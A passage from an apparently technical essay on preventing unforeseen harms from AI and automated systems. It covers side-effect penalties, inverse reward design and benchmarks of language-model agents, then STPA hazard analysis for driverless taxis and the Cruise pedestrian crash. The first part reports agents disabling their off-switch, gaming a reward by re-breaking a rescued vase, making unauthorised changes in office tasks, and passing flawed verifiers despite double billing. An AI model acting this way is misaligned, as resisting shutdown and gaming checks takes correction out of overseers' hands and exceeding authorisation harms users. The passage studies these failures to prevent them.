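Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how heavily to penalize that difference. A detour around the vase reduces the reward only slightly, so the penalty for breaking the vase makes the detour worthwhile, but the reward for an omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs.

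Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of possible states, and R(s; x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. For each state x, the formula computes how much harder x is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, then averages these losses over all states.

Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either whole or broken, which gives 1,024 possible states. Each state counts as 1 if the agent can reach it and 0 if it cannot. While all ten vases are whole, the agent can reach every state by choosing which to break. Once it breaks one, it can reach only 512, so it receives a penalty of 0.5 without anyone having to tell it that vases matter.

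But a second broken vase raises the penalty only to 0.75, and the tenth adds just 0.001, although its owner might miss it as much as the first. The formula counts lost states but ignores how much people value them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help, but the weights would again depend on what people thought to give feedback about.

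Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not resemble what people want. For each one, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the total reward it could expect from that function, with later rewards counting for less, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the formulas are

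penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

The penalty applies to any action that changes the agent's ability to pursue many other goals, whether the change is a gain or a loss. If it applied only to losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on improves its ability to pursue almost any goal.

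Turner and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. They generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to make the agent cautious, though none described the side effects it was supposed to avoid. This is the best evidence that a constraint can prevent harms its designers never listed. But λ, the number that sets the agent's caution, has to be right. In these worlds, reaching the goal gave the agent a reward of 1 but ended the run, and with it any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals, so the agent also received the full penalty λ. With λ above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward and the agent never finished its task.

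#### The choice of baseline

Both methods compare the world with a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines what counts as a side effect. An obvious choice is the state in which the agent started, but this gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent took the sushi off the belt because nobody could undo the change once the customer had eaten it.

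They also tried comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This stops the agent interfering with the sushi but creates a different problem. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off the end of a belt. It collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase was broken in the comparison world.

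Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removed both bad incentives in the tests, but it can miss delayed effects, since a vase is still intact just after the agent puts it on the belt. One version of their agent disabled its off-switch for a related reason. The penalty covered only one step ahead, and an agent that did nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it at once counted as very little change. The remedy is to simulate what happens over many steps if the agent does nothing further, which requires a good model of the world.

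Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee all over the car is no worse than a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default but say that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. The safe stop has the same problem, because whether a default is harmless depends on the situation. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction as its baseline.

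#### Side effects of language-model agents

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a gridworld. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents by using scores from a group of overseers and adjusting the penalty's strength according to observed violations. Researchers have more often looked for side effects when evaluating these agents, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

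For each of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes the user authorised and counts any other change, apart from some bookkeeping, as a violation. Listing what is allowed is feasible for a short office task, and it removes the need to list harms. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer, and an agent that also comments on the company's internal ticket commits a violation. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included such a change.

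The office test does not count anything an agent only reads. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines cases in which reading is the harmful step, because it permanently removes an option the agent will need later. An agent could do this and still get a clean result in the office test, since it changed nothing without permission.

Even a check for unwanted changes can miss some of them. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines the programs that decide whether an agent has passed two popular tests. In one task, an agent must request payment from three colleagues who have not paid for a dinner. The checker verified which database tables had changed, whether existing requests were intact and whether each new request matched an expected debt. It did not count the new requests, so it also passed a run that billed one colleague twice. Developers also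 use these verdicts as rewards in training, where this one would not discourage double billing.

Abrich added a rule that counts the requests, and a similar rule for a task about adding songs to a queue. The new rules rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted all six correct ones. He then tried them on earlier runs by real agents. In one run, the agent queued the right songs but also started playing music, which nobody had asked for, and the improved checker accepted the run.

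A deeper objection to penalising change is that side effects are only a proxy for harm to other people, since nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Summers Stay (2018) endorses this argument from earlier work in *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, and concludes that a system needs a rich model of what its actions lead to and what people want. Such a model would make the penalty more accurate, but building it would require solving most of the problem that the penalty was meant to avoid.

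### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers write an objective with particular situations in mind. It is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence of what they want elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this observation into a method. Its inputs are the reward function w̃ that the designer wrote and the training environment M that the designer had in view. Its output is a probability for each objective w that the designer might really have:

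P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) · P(w)

P(w) is the prior probability that w is the intended objective. The other factor on the right is the probability that a designer who wanted w would have written w̃ for that environment. This is high if w̃ produces behaviour there that w also favours. The agent then plans cautiously in new environments, taking account of all the objectives that remain plausible.

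A designer trains a delivery robot on grass and gravel, with a small penalty for crossing grass, and the robot later comes to a pond. Because training included no water, the designer would have written the same reward whether they thought water was harmless or disastrous, so the robot cannot infer from the reward which they believed. A cautious robot would go around the pond. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) illustrates two kinds of caution. The agent can sample 100 possible objectives and plan for the worst of them, or it can reduce each state's reward by an amount that grows with how much the objectives differ on that state.

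The method handles the pond even though no one named water as a hazard, but only if the pond was absent from the training environment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the written reward is correct for that environment. If the training ground had flower beds and the designer forgot to mention them, the robot would learn to cut across them. The method would then treat the omission as evidence that the designer did not mind.

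The robot must also be able to represent what is new. If it describes terrain only by height and slope, it can't distinguish a pond from a flat field, so the pond won't make it uncertain. Caution applies to everything unfamiliar, including a new footpath that would have been a useful shortcut. If every route crosses something new, a sufficiently cautious robot will not deliver anything.

### The harms these constraints can reach

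The objection is therefore partly right, because designers can prevent harms they never thought of if those harms show up in a variable that someone chose to measure, such as the distance to an obstacle, the number of states the system can still reach or the records in a database. Constraining a broader variable prevents more of these harms, but it also forbids more harmless behaviour, which makes the system less useful. Harms that leave the measured variable within its limits remain in H minus L, and a strong optimiser will still cause them if doing so improves its score.

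## Choosing losses and hazards and drawing the control structure

STPA has four steps. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. In the last two steps, they search this diagram for dangerous commands and the reasons a controller might give them. Analysts can revise the early steps, but until they do, the search covers only the hazards and controllers they have already identified.

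Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city. Software drives each taxi, and staff in a remote operations centre watch the fleet and help taxis that get stuck. A regulator grants the company its permit.

### From stakeholders to losses

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and rewording each answer as a loss. A loss should not mention a component or a cause, so "brake failure" does not belong on the list. For the taxi service, the result might be:

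| Stakeholders | What they value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, pedestrians, other road users | Life and health | L-1: Death or injury |
| The company, owners of nearby property | Vehicles and property | L-2: Damage to a taxi or other property |
| Passengers, the company | Completed journeys | L-3: A passenger's journey fails |
| Fire, ambulance and police crews, residents | Clear roads | L-4: Emergency services or other traffic cannot get through |
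| Passengers, passers-by whom the cameras film | Privacy | L-5: Sensitive information leaks |

L-4 lets an analyst recognize a badly parked taxi as hazardous because it is in the way, without first imagining a fire, a late engine and a victim. It is also the loss that a company working alone would be most likely to leave out. The company might think it redundant, since L-1 already covers death, the worst result of a delayed fire engine.

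*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives four example losses for a car: death or serious injury, damage to the car or to objects outside it, a failed journey, and dissatisfied customers. The list is a teaching example and ends in "etc.", but an analyst who copied it would have no loss specific to the fire crew. Leveson and Thomas name users, producers, customers and operators as examples of stakeholders. Unlike these groups, a fire crew has no dealings with the product until a taxi blocks its way.

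A real analysis has a similar weakness. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine that adjusts its beam as the tumour moves. Medical physicists ran the analysis with hospital staff, and together they listed four losses: harm to the patient from treatment, other harm to patients, staff or visitors, damage to equipment, and damage to the department's reputation. One hazard they listed is that adjusting the beam does not improve the patient's outcome or quality of life, but they linked it only to the department's reputation. A patient would probably have added another loss, such as a treatment that does not work. The analysis still includes the hazard, but a team that ranked its results by the losses behind them, as Leveson and Thomas suggest, would rank it only as a threat to reputation.

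Leveson and Thomas also advise analysts to record any loss they deliberately exclude. The taxi company might exclude the lost income of human taxi drivers, for example. If it writes this down, someone can at least challenge the decision.

### Setting the system boundary

A hazard is a state of the system, so analysts have to decide what the system includes. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. For the taxi service, these are the cars, their software, the remote staff and the company's management. The weather, other traffic and the city's fire stations are outside the system. The company cannot redesign the regulator, so the regulator is outside too, but it still appears in the control structure because it gives the company orders.

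If the system boundary included only the car, a shortage of remote staff would be part of the environment. Engineers would then design the car to cope with the shortage, as they would with bad weather, even though the company could hire more people.

Analysts often have to narrow the system to keep the work manageable. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, uses an autonomous work machine as its example. It suggests leaving out maintenance, restarts and shutdowns, reducing the number of vehicles, or considering only some weather conditions. Each of these limits would leave gaps in an analysis of the taxis. For example, leaving out charging would exclude the Waymo cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic, and analysing a single taxi would exclude a queue of them.

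Berger therefore wants teams to make these choices consciously and with advice from people who know the system. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues used a form for this, with rows for people, locations, equipment, activities and timeframe. In each row, the team writes down what it includes and excludes. The form makes exclusions visible, but only those the team has thought of.

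Hindmarsh and colleagues treated the parts of the radiotherapy machine that its manufacturer controls as black boxes, because the hospital could change only their settings. This follows the advice about control, but it leaves the tracking algorithms inside those parts largely unexamined. A taxi company that bought its driving software from another firm could draw its boundary in the same place, but it would then know less about that software, which does most of the driving, than about any other controller.

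### Writing the hazards

Leveson and Thomas recommend stating a hazard as the system, followed by the unsafe condition and the losses it could lead to. The analyst inverts the condition to get the constraint.

| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: A moving taxi is closer than the minimum distance to a person, vehicle or object [L-1, L-2] | SC-1: A moving taxi must keep at least the minimum distance from people, vehicles and objects |
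| H-2: A taxi drives outside its operational design domain or on a closed road [L-1, L-2, L-4] | SC-2: A taxi must stay within its operational design domain and off closed roads |
| H-3: A taxi obstructs a road, an entrance or an emergency scene [L-1, L-2, L-4] | SC-3: A taxi must not obstruct roads, entrances or emergency scenes |
| H-4: A taxi traps people on board or exposes them to harmful heat, fumes or force [L-1] | SC-4: People must be able to leave a stopped taxi, and the taxi must protect them from harmful heat, fumes and force |
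| H-5: A taxi cannot finish a journey it has begun [L-3] | SC-5: A taxi must be able to finish any journey it begins |
| H-6: The company releases recordings or travel records to someone with no right to them [L-5] | SC-6: The company must release recordings and travel records only to people with a right to them |

Another constraint, SC-7, applies once a hazard has occurred. If a taxi obstructs a road, an entrance or an emergency scene, the company must detect this and clear the way. The constraint leaves the method open because, as Leveson and Thomas warn, naming a solution this early can lead a team to overlook better ones. Here, a better one might be to give fire crews a way to move the taxi themselves.

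A hazard must also be a state that nobody ever wants. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because aircraft have to fly. A taxi being close to a person is not one either, because passengers have to walk up to the car, so H-1 applies only to a moving taxi.

None of the six hazards includes a cause. If H-1 were written as "the brakes fail and the taxi hits the car in front", the team would look for reasons the brakes might fail and could miss a taxi with working brakes whose software misjudges the road surface. As written, H-1 covers ice, a dirty camera, an outdated map and causes that nobody has imagined. It also covers the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, because the taxi was moving with a person underneath. "A taxi drives into a pedestrian" would not clearly cover that case, because the collision had already happened.

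Small differences in wording can matter too. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazards that two contractors listed for the same British military equipment, to be mounted on a land vehicle. One wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level". The first covers damage to the operator's hearing, while the second could also cover an enemy hearing the vehicle.

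A hazard can also be too broad. "The taxi is in an unsafe state" covers everything, but engineers can't tell from it what to prevent. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts who wrote hazards like this struggled with the later steps and missed important cases. One of their own examples, a vehicle that does not maintain "safe distance" from obstacles, is nearly too broad as well. H-1 avoids this problem only if someone defines the minimum distance, for instance with the RSS formula.

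Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because a long list is harder to review and check for gaps. The detail can go into sub-hazards, which analysts find by asking what someone would need to control to prevent the hazard. For H-3, this includes where a taxi stops, how long it stays there and whether it gives way to a siren. Hindmarsh and colleagues list twelve hazards, four of which are sub-hazards. One of the other eight is physical injury to patients or staff, which Leveson and Thomas would call a loss rather than a hazard.

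Broad wording helps with unforeseen causes of a listed hazard, but not with a hazardous state that nobody listed. If the company had not thought about privacy, H-1 to H-5 would not have revealed the omission. A team can look for such omissions by comparing its list with other people's. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023) offers a set of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems in general.

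### How the choice of people changes the list

Berger recommends that someone experienced in STPA lead the team and that at least one member know the system well. Several studies suggest that two teams meeting this standard would still write different lists.

Caseley and colleagues studied two contractors competing for the same order. Both had the same user requirements, followed the same safety standard and employed analysts of similar competence. They spent almost the same time on three related tasks, 344 and 350 hours. Halfway through the design phase, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, but only 22 were on both lists. One contractor had missed excessive vibration, and the other inadequate ventilation.

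By the end of the phase, the contractors' lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. This convergence is encouraging, though a different auditor matched the lists each time and the matching took judgement. Some of the remaining differences arose because the contractors had designed different equipment. The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but for two others, one contractor's rating was negligible and the other's was catastrophic. Differences in design explained some of these disagreements too. For instance, one design used more toxic materials.

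Design differences matter less when the plants are nearly identical. In *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019), Schmidt and Herbig compared HAZOP studies of two industrial processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's.

More experienced people do not always identify more hazards. In *Workplace hazard identification and management*, Bahn (2013) had 77 employees of an underground mine in Western Australia work in teams to list obvious, trivial, emerging and hidden hazards. Most teams found eight to twelve of each type. The least experienced team found no more than five of any type, but some of the longest-serving employees and supervisors also found few. Caseley and colleagues cite earlier research in which the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

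Combining people's work seems to help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* compared participants' results from Net-HARMS, another systems-based method, with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly better, as one would expect if people miss different things. This is a reason for the taxi company to have people write their lists separately before meeting to discuss them.

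People outside the industry can identify other kinds of harm. In *Particip-AI* (2024), nearly 300 members of the public described possible uses of AI and the harms that might follow. They raised some harms that experts had covered less fully, including distrust of institutions, but seldom mentioned environmental harms, which experts do discuss. The taxi company would therefore do better to have both engineers and outsiders on its team.

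Outsiders also need help from people who know how the work is done. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted hazard analysis to find unfair treatment in recruitment. They used known sources of bias as prompts but concluded that these were not enough without detailed knowledge of the process. They relied for that knowledge on staff at the machinery company and the university where they applied the method.

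None of these studies compared lists from STPA's first step. But that step gives a team fewer prompts than a HAZOP, which goes through a plant one deviation at a time, so there is little reason to expect STPA teams to agree more closely than HAZOP teams do.

### Drawing the control structure

In the control structure, controllers with more authority go nearer the top. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. For the taxi service, a first version contains these links, from top to bottom:

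| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Company management | Permits, rules, orders to suspend service | Incident reports |
| Company management | Remote staff | Procedures, training, staffing levels | Shift reports |
| Company management | Vehicle software | Software updates, limits on where and when to drive | Driving logs |
| Remote staff | Vehicle software | Stop, take another route, proceed | Location, video, requests for help |
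| Vehicle software | Brakes, steering, motor, doors | Brake, steer, accelerate, unlock | Speed, camera and radar data, battery charge |

At this stage, the diagram needs only one arrow for a "stop" command from the remote staff, even though the command might pass through a computer, a mobile network and a receiver in the car. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a few broad boxes and adding detail later, when analysts look for the causes of unsafe commands. The arrow shows that remote staff have a way to tell a taxi to stop, but the taxi may not stop.

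It can be hard to decide who controls whom. A passenger who presses the help button gets a response from the remote staff but has no authority over them. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about pilots, who can oblige air traffic controllers to respond by declaring an emergency but do not command them. They consider mistakes about who controls whom fairly harmless, because if someone draws a command as feedback, a later step will still examine what happens when it is late or missing.

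### Responsibilities, process models and feedback

Analysts then use the constraints to decide what each controller is responsible for. Each responsibility determines what the controller's process model must contain, and therefore what feedback the controller needs. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake controller is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding. Wheel speeds can supply that information.

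Some of the taxi service's responsibilities are:

| Controller | Responsibility | Contents of the process model | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle software | R-1: Keep the minimum distance while moving [SC-1] | Positions and speeds of nearby people and objects, including anyone under the car | Cameras, radar, sensors beneath the car |
| Vehicle software | R-2: Stop only where the taxi obstructs nothing [SC-3] | Which places must stay clear | Map, cameras, microphones that pick up sirens |
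| Remote staff | R-3: Clear a taxi that is obstructing something [SC-7] | Where the taxi is and what it is blocking | Location, video, calls from emergency crews |
| Company management | R-4: Provide enough remote staff and charged taxis [SC-5, SC-7] | How many taxis are waiting for help, and how much charge each has | Waiting times, battery charge |
| Regulator | R-5: Restrict a service that keeps breaking its constraints [SC-1 to SC-6] | How often this happens | Company reports, complaints from the public and fire crews |

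This exercise exposes gaps in the first version. To carry out R-3, the remote staff need to know that a taxi is blocking a fire station. The taxi can report that it has stopped, but if its software did not recognise the entrance, it cannot report what it is blocking. The first version gave the remote staff no other source of information, so the company needs to add one, such as a telephone line for fire crews. The regulator has a similar problem if its only feedback comes from the company's reports, because what it knows about the service then depends on what the company chooses to record.

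Listing responsibilities also helps when automation replaces people. Thomas shows the control structure of a self-driving test car running Baidu's Apollo driving software. In the diagram, two safety drivers sit above the software and can brake and steer by hand. A driverless taxi has no safety drivers, so its designers have to assign everything the drivers did to another controller. The designers are unlikely to forget braking, but they may miss tasks that nobody wrote down, such as noticing smoke in the cabin or a collapsed passenger.

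### Missing controllers and physical relations

The first version of the taxi diagram omits an important controller, the police officer at an accident who can order a taxi to stop, turn round or stay out of a closed lane. Adding the officer also reveals missing feedback. A human driver can nod or slow down to show they have understood, but if the taxi is empty, the company has to provide some other sign.

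Leveson and Thomas recommend checking that every physical process has a controller and that the responsibilities contain no gaps or conflicts. The diagram without the officer could pass the first check, since the software already controls the brakes and steering. Reviewers would find the gap only if they thought about who directs traffic at an accident. This omission is more serious than drawing a command as feedback, because in the next step analysts go through the commands on the diagram one by one and would miss the officer's.

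The people who work with a system are well placed to notice such gaps. At the hospital, Hindmarsh and colleagues drew the diagram and the clinical staff reviewed it. They drafted it over two online meetings, revised it by email and went through it in person several months later. The diagram contained 12 subsystems and 21 commands, and both teams kept correcting it as they learned more about the system.

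Even a carefully reviewed control structure leaves out relations that involve neither commands nor information. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually capture purely physical relations, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. In 2013, two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system that opened valves to clear smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system. Analysts could have drawn that power supply as an extra input. But a taxi's control structure would have no arrow showing that an overheating battery could damage the door locks beside it.

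The same is true of the space between vehicles. Two taxis might stop on opposite sides of a narrow street, where either one alone would leave room to pass but together they block it. They exchange no commands, so nothing on the diagram connects them. H-3 covers the blocked street because a hazard can be defined as a physical state, whatever causes it. Analysts need a street map as well as the control structure to see how the blockage could happen.

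## Finding unsafe commands and their causes

In STPA's third step, after drawing the control structure, a team asks when each command would be dangerous. In the fourth, it asks why a controller would give a dangerous command and what could keep a safe command from working.

### Writing down an unsafe command

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Withholding a command can also be a UCA. Leveson and Thomas give every UCA five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. In "the vehicle software does not provide the brake command when a person is in the taxi's path [H-1]", the vehicle software is the controller, "does not provide" is the type, "brake" is the command, and the person in the path is the context. H-1 is the hazard of a moving taxi coming too close to someone.

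Braking is dangerous only in some contexts, since engineers would have left out a command that was always dangerous. Analysts therefore have to state the context in every UCA, and they have to describe the real situation, which may differ from the controller's process model. "The software pulls over when it wrongly registers nobody nearby" combines an unsafe command with one of its causes, and the cause belongs in step four.

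There are four types of UCA. A controller can withhold a command that is needed, or give one that does harm. It can give a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order. If the command has a duration, the controller can also stop it too soon or continue it for too long. For "brake", with X standing for a limit that engineers set later, the result might be:

| Type | Unsafe control actions for "brake" |
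|---|---|
| Not provided | The software does not brake when a person is in the taxi's path [H-1] |
| Provided | The software brakes too weakly for a wet road when the car ahead is stopping [H-1]; it brakes to a halt across a fire station's entrance when the road ahead is clear [H-3] |
| Too early, too late, wrong order | The software brakes more than X seconds after a person enters the taxi's path [H-1] |
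| Stopped too soon, applied too long | The software releases the brakes on a hill when a person is standing just below the taxi [H-1]; it keeps them on at a junction after a police officer waves the taxi through [H-3] |

Weak braking comes under "provided" because the software does give the command, but with the wrong force. Braking too hard, or harder on one side than the other, would go in the same row.

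The taxi's diagram shows the vehicle software as one controller that steers, accelerates and brakes, so it does not include a "pull over" command. To analyse that command, the team can split the software into a planner, which chooses manoeuvres, and a motion controller, which carries them out. "Pull over" is then a command from the planner.

| Type | Unsafe control actions for "pull over" |
|---|---|
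| Not provided | The planner does not pull over when an ambulance is stuck behind the taxi [H-3] |
| Provided | The planner pulls over when a person is beneath the taxi [H-1]; it pulls over when the only free space is a fire station's entrance [H-3] |
| Too early, too late, wrong order | After a collision, the planner pulls over before anyone has established where the injured person is [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon, applied too long | The planner abandons the manoeuvre when the taxi is across two lanes [H-3]; it keeps looking for a space when the cabin is filling with smoke [H-4] |

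Analysts invert each unsafe control action (UCA) to get a constraint on one controller. For example, the planner must not pull over while a person is beneath the taxi. Analysts keep a UCA on the list even if there is a safeguard, such as remote staff who can stop the taxi, because it may not work in the worst case. They treat people's commands the same way. For example, a remote worker might tell a taxi to proceed when a fire hose is lying across the road.

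This step can also expose a gap in the list of hazards. Suppose an analyst writes that the software unlocks the doors when the taxi has stopped beside fast traffic. A passenger could step out in front of a car, but none of the taxi's six listed hazards covers this situation. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider adding a hazard. But the analyst first has to recognise that the command is dangerous without a listed hazard to compare it with.

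### Whether the four types are complete

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete" but give no proof, though the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A controller either gives a command or does not. If withholding it leads to a hazard, the type is "not provided". If the controller gives it, that single command can differ from a safe one only in what it orders, when it starts or how long it lasts, and these differences correspond to the other three types.

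Harder cases also fit the four types, with some interpretation. Brakes that pulse on and off can count as a series of badly timed commands. Two commands may be safe separately but dangerous together, such as "brake" from the software and "proceed" from the remote staff. An analyst can then treat one command as part of the other's context. Since a context can contain anything, the four types can cover any dangerous command. The claim is therefore sound, but it follows largely from the definitions.

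The number four is also partly a convention. Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), uses only "provided" and "not provided" in its formal definition and treats timing as part of the context. Thomas keeps "too early" and "too late" as separate columns in his tables because analysts find more problems when prompted to consider them. He also notes that early trials of STPA did not include "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after his procedure found unsafe commands that earlier analyses had missed.

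The proof covers only the ways a given command can be unsafe in a given context, judged against a given hazard. The team may still have missed a command, context or hazard. For example, the police officer's orders get no row if the diagram omits them. And if nobody has listed a hazard involving passengers and passing traffic, an analyst can go through all four types for "unlock" and judge every one safe.

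### Counting the contexts

Thomas's thesis makes the search for contexts more systematic. He writes a hazardous control action as

(SC, T, CA, Co)

where SC is the controller, T is either "provided" or "not provided", CA is the command and Co is the context. A context is a set of variables, each with one value, such as "train motion: stopped". To count as hazardous, the action must be able to cause at least one listed hazard. The analyst lists the variables that the hazards make relevant, forms every combination of their values, and judges the command in each one.

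One of Thomas's examples is a valve in a nuclear power plant that isolates a steam generator from the rest of the cooling system. Closing the valve contains a leak but also cuts off the reactor's normal cooling, so backup systems have to take over. Four variables matter: whether a tube in the steam generator has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe is leaking, whether the steam line is leaking, and whether the backup cooling is adequate. Each has two values, so there are 16 contexts. In each context he judges four possibilities (closing the valve, closing it too early, closing it too late and not closing it), which gives 64 cells. The handbook's four types would also give 64.

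In seven of the 16 contexts, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. All seven combined a leak or rupture with inadequate backup cooling. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas found that earlier safety analyses might not have examined these contexts for this valve. Existing controllers ignored the state of the backup cooling and might close the valve after any rupture. This is good evidence that checking every combination can reveal dangers experts have overlooked, even when they know all the variables.

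Thomas also uses the tables to derive requirements. Let HP mean that giving a command in a context causes some hazard, HNP mean that withholding it does, and R mean that the controller is required to give it. A safe set of requirements must satisfy

HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ not R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

for every hazard H, controller, command and context. If both left-hand sides are true for the same command and context, no value of R satisfies both lines. A computer can find these conflicts, but people have to resolve them by changing the design or choosing the lesser harm.

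For the taxi's "pull over" command, a team might choose four two-valued variables: whether the taxi is in a traffic lane, whether there is a free space at the kerb, whether an emergency vehicle is approaching, and whether the taxi is fit to drive. This again gives 16 contexts and 64 cells. Now suppose someone adds the position of anyone the taxi has hit, with three values: nobody hit, clear of the taxi, or against or beneath it. The number of contexts rises to 48 and the number of cells to 192. Here are six of the new cells, for an undamaged taxi that is blocking an ambulance and has a free space beside it:

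| Position of anyone hit | Planner pulls over | Planner does not pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hit | Safe | Unsafe [H-3] |
| Clear of the taxi | Safe | Unsafe [H-3] |
| Against or beneath the taxi | Unsafe [H-1] | Unsafe [H-3] |

The last row is a conflict. The taxi should stay where it is, and the company should find another way to get the ambulance through.

The table has cells only for the variables that the team includes. If a team never considered that a person might be under the taxi, its table would have 64 cells, and the team could fill in all of them without seeing any sign that a variable was missing. Thomas writes that his algorithm generates a superset of the hazardous control actions, so engineers only have to remove the harmless ones. But the algorithm starts from hazards, controllers, commands, variables and values that people supply, so its list is a superset only of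 the dangers that can be described with those inputs.

Missing hazards have the same effect. Thomas's simplest example is a controller for train doors, with three hazards: the doors close on someone, they open when the train is moving or outside a station, or people cannot get out in an emergency. One table cell covers the case where the doors do not open while the train is stopped at a platform, with no emergency and nobody in the doorway. Thomas marks this case as safe, but explains in a footnote that it would be hazardous if the analysis counted inconvenience to passengers.

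Broader variables leave fewer gaps. The variable "Is anyone within the minimum distance?" covers a person beneath the taxi, whether or not the team thought of one. It has only two values, so it also produces a smaller table than the three-valued variable. Ten two-valued variables produce 4,096 cells and twenty produce more than four million, so a team working by hand has a strong reason to leave variables out. Thomas proposes starting with broad variables and using software to fill in the detail, and language models can now draft such tables.

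### The accident in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman beneath it. Cruise (2024) published an outside investigation, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the investigation to reconstruct the events.

The empty taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the taxi and then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

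| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off to pull over |
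| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman notes that the investigators identified no hardware or software failure.

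In STPA's terms, the taxi braked too late and then pulled over when a person was beneath it. The investigators calculated that it could have avoided her only if the software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, and the software commanded braking about half a second later. Koopman concludes that the taxi had enough time to avoid her if it had responded immediately. But if the software had waited for her to enter the lane, it would have needed to respond with no delay.

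The software had earlier warning, since a camera had recorded the Nissan hitting the woman more than two seconds before that point. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked these paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own route, not with each other. In a context table, a possible collision between other road users would be another missing variable.

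The investigators thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. They also wrote that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on, so the decision to pull over is harder to defend than the late braking.

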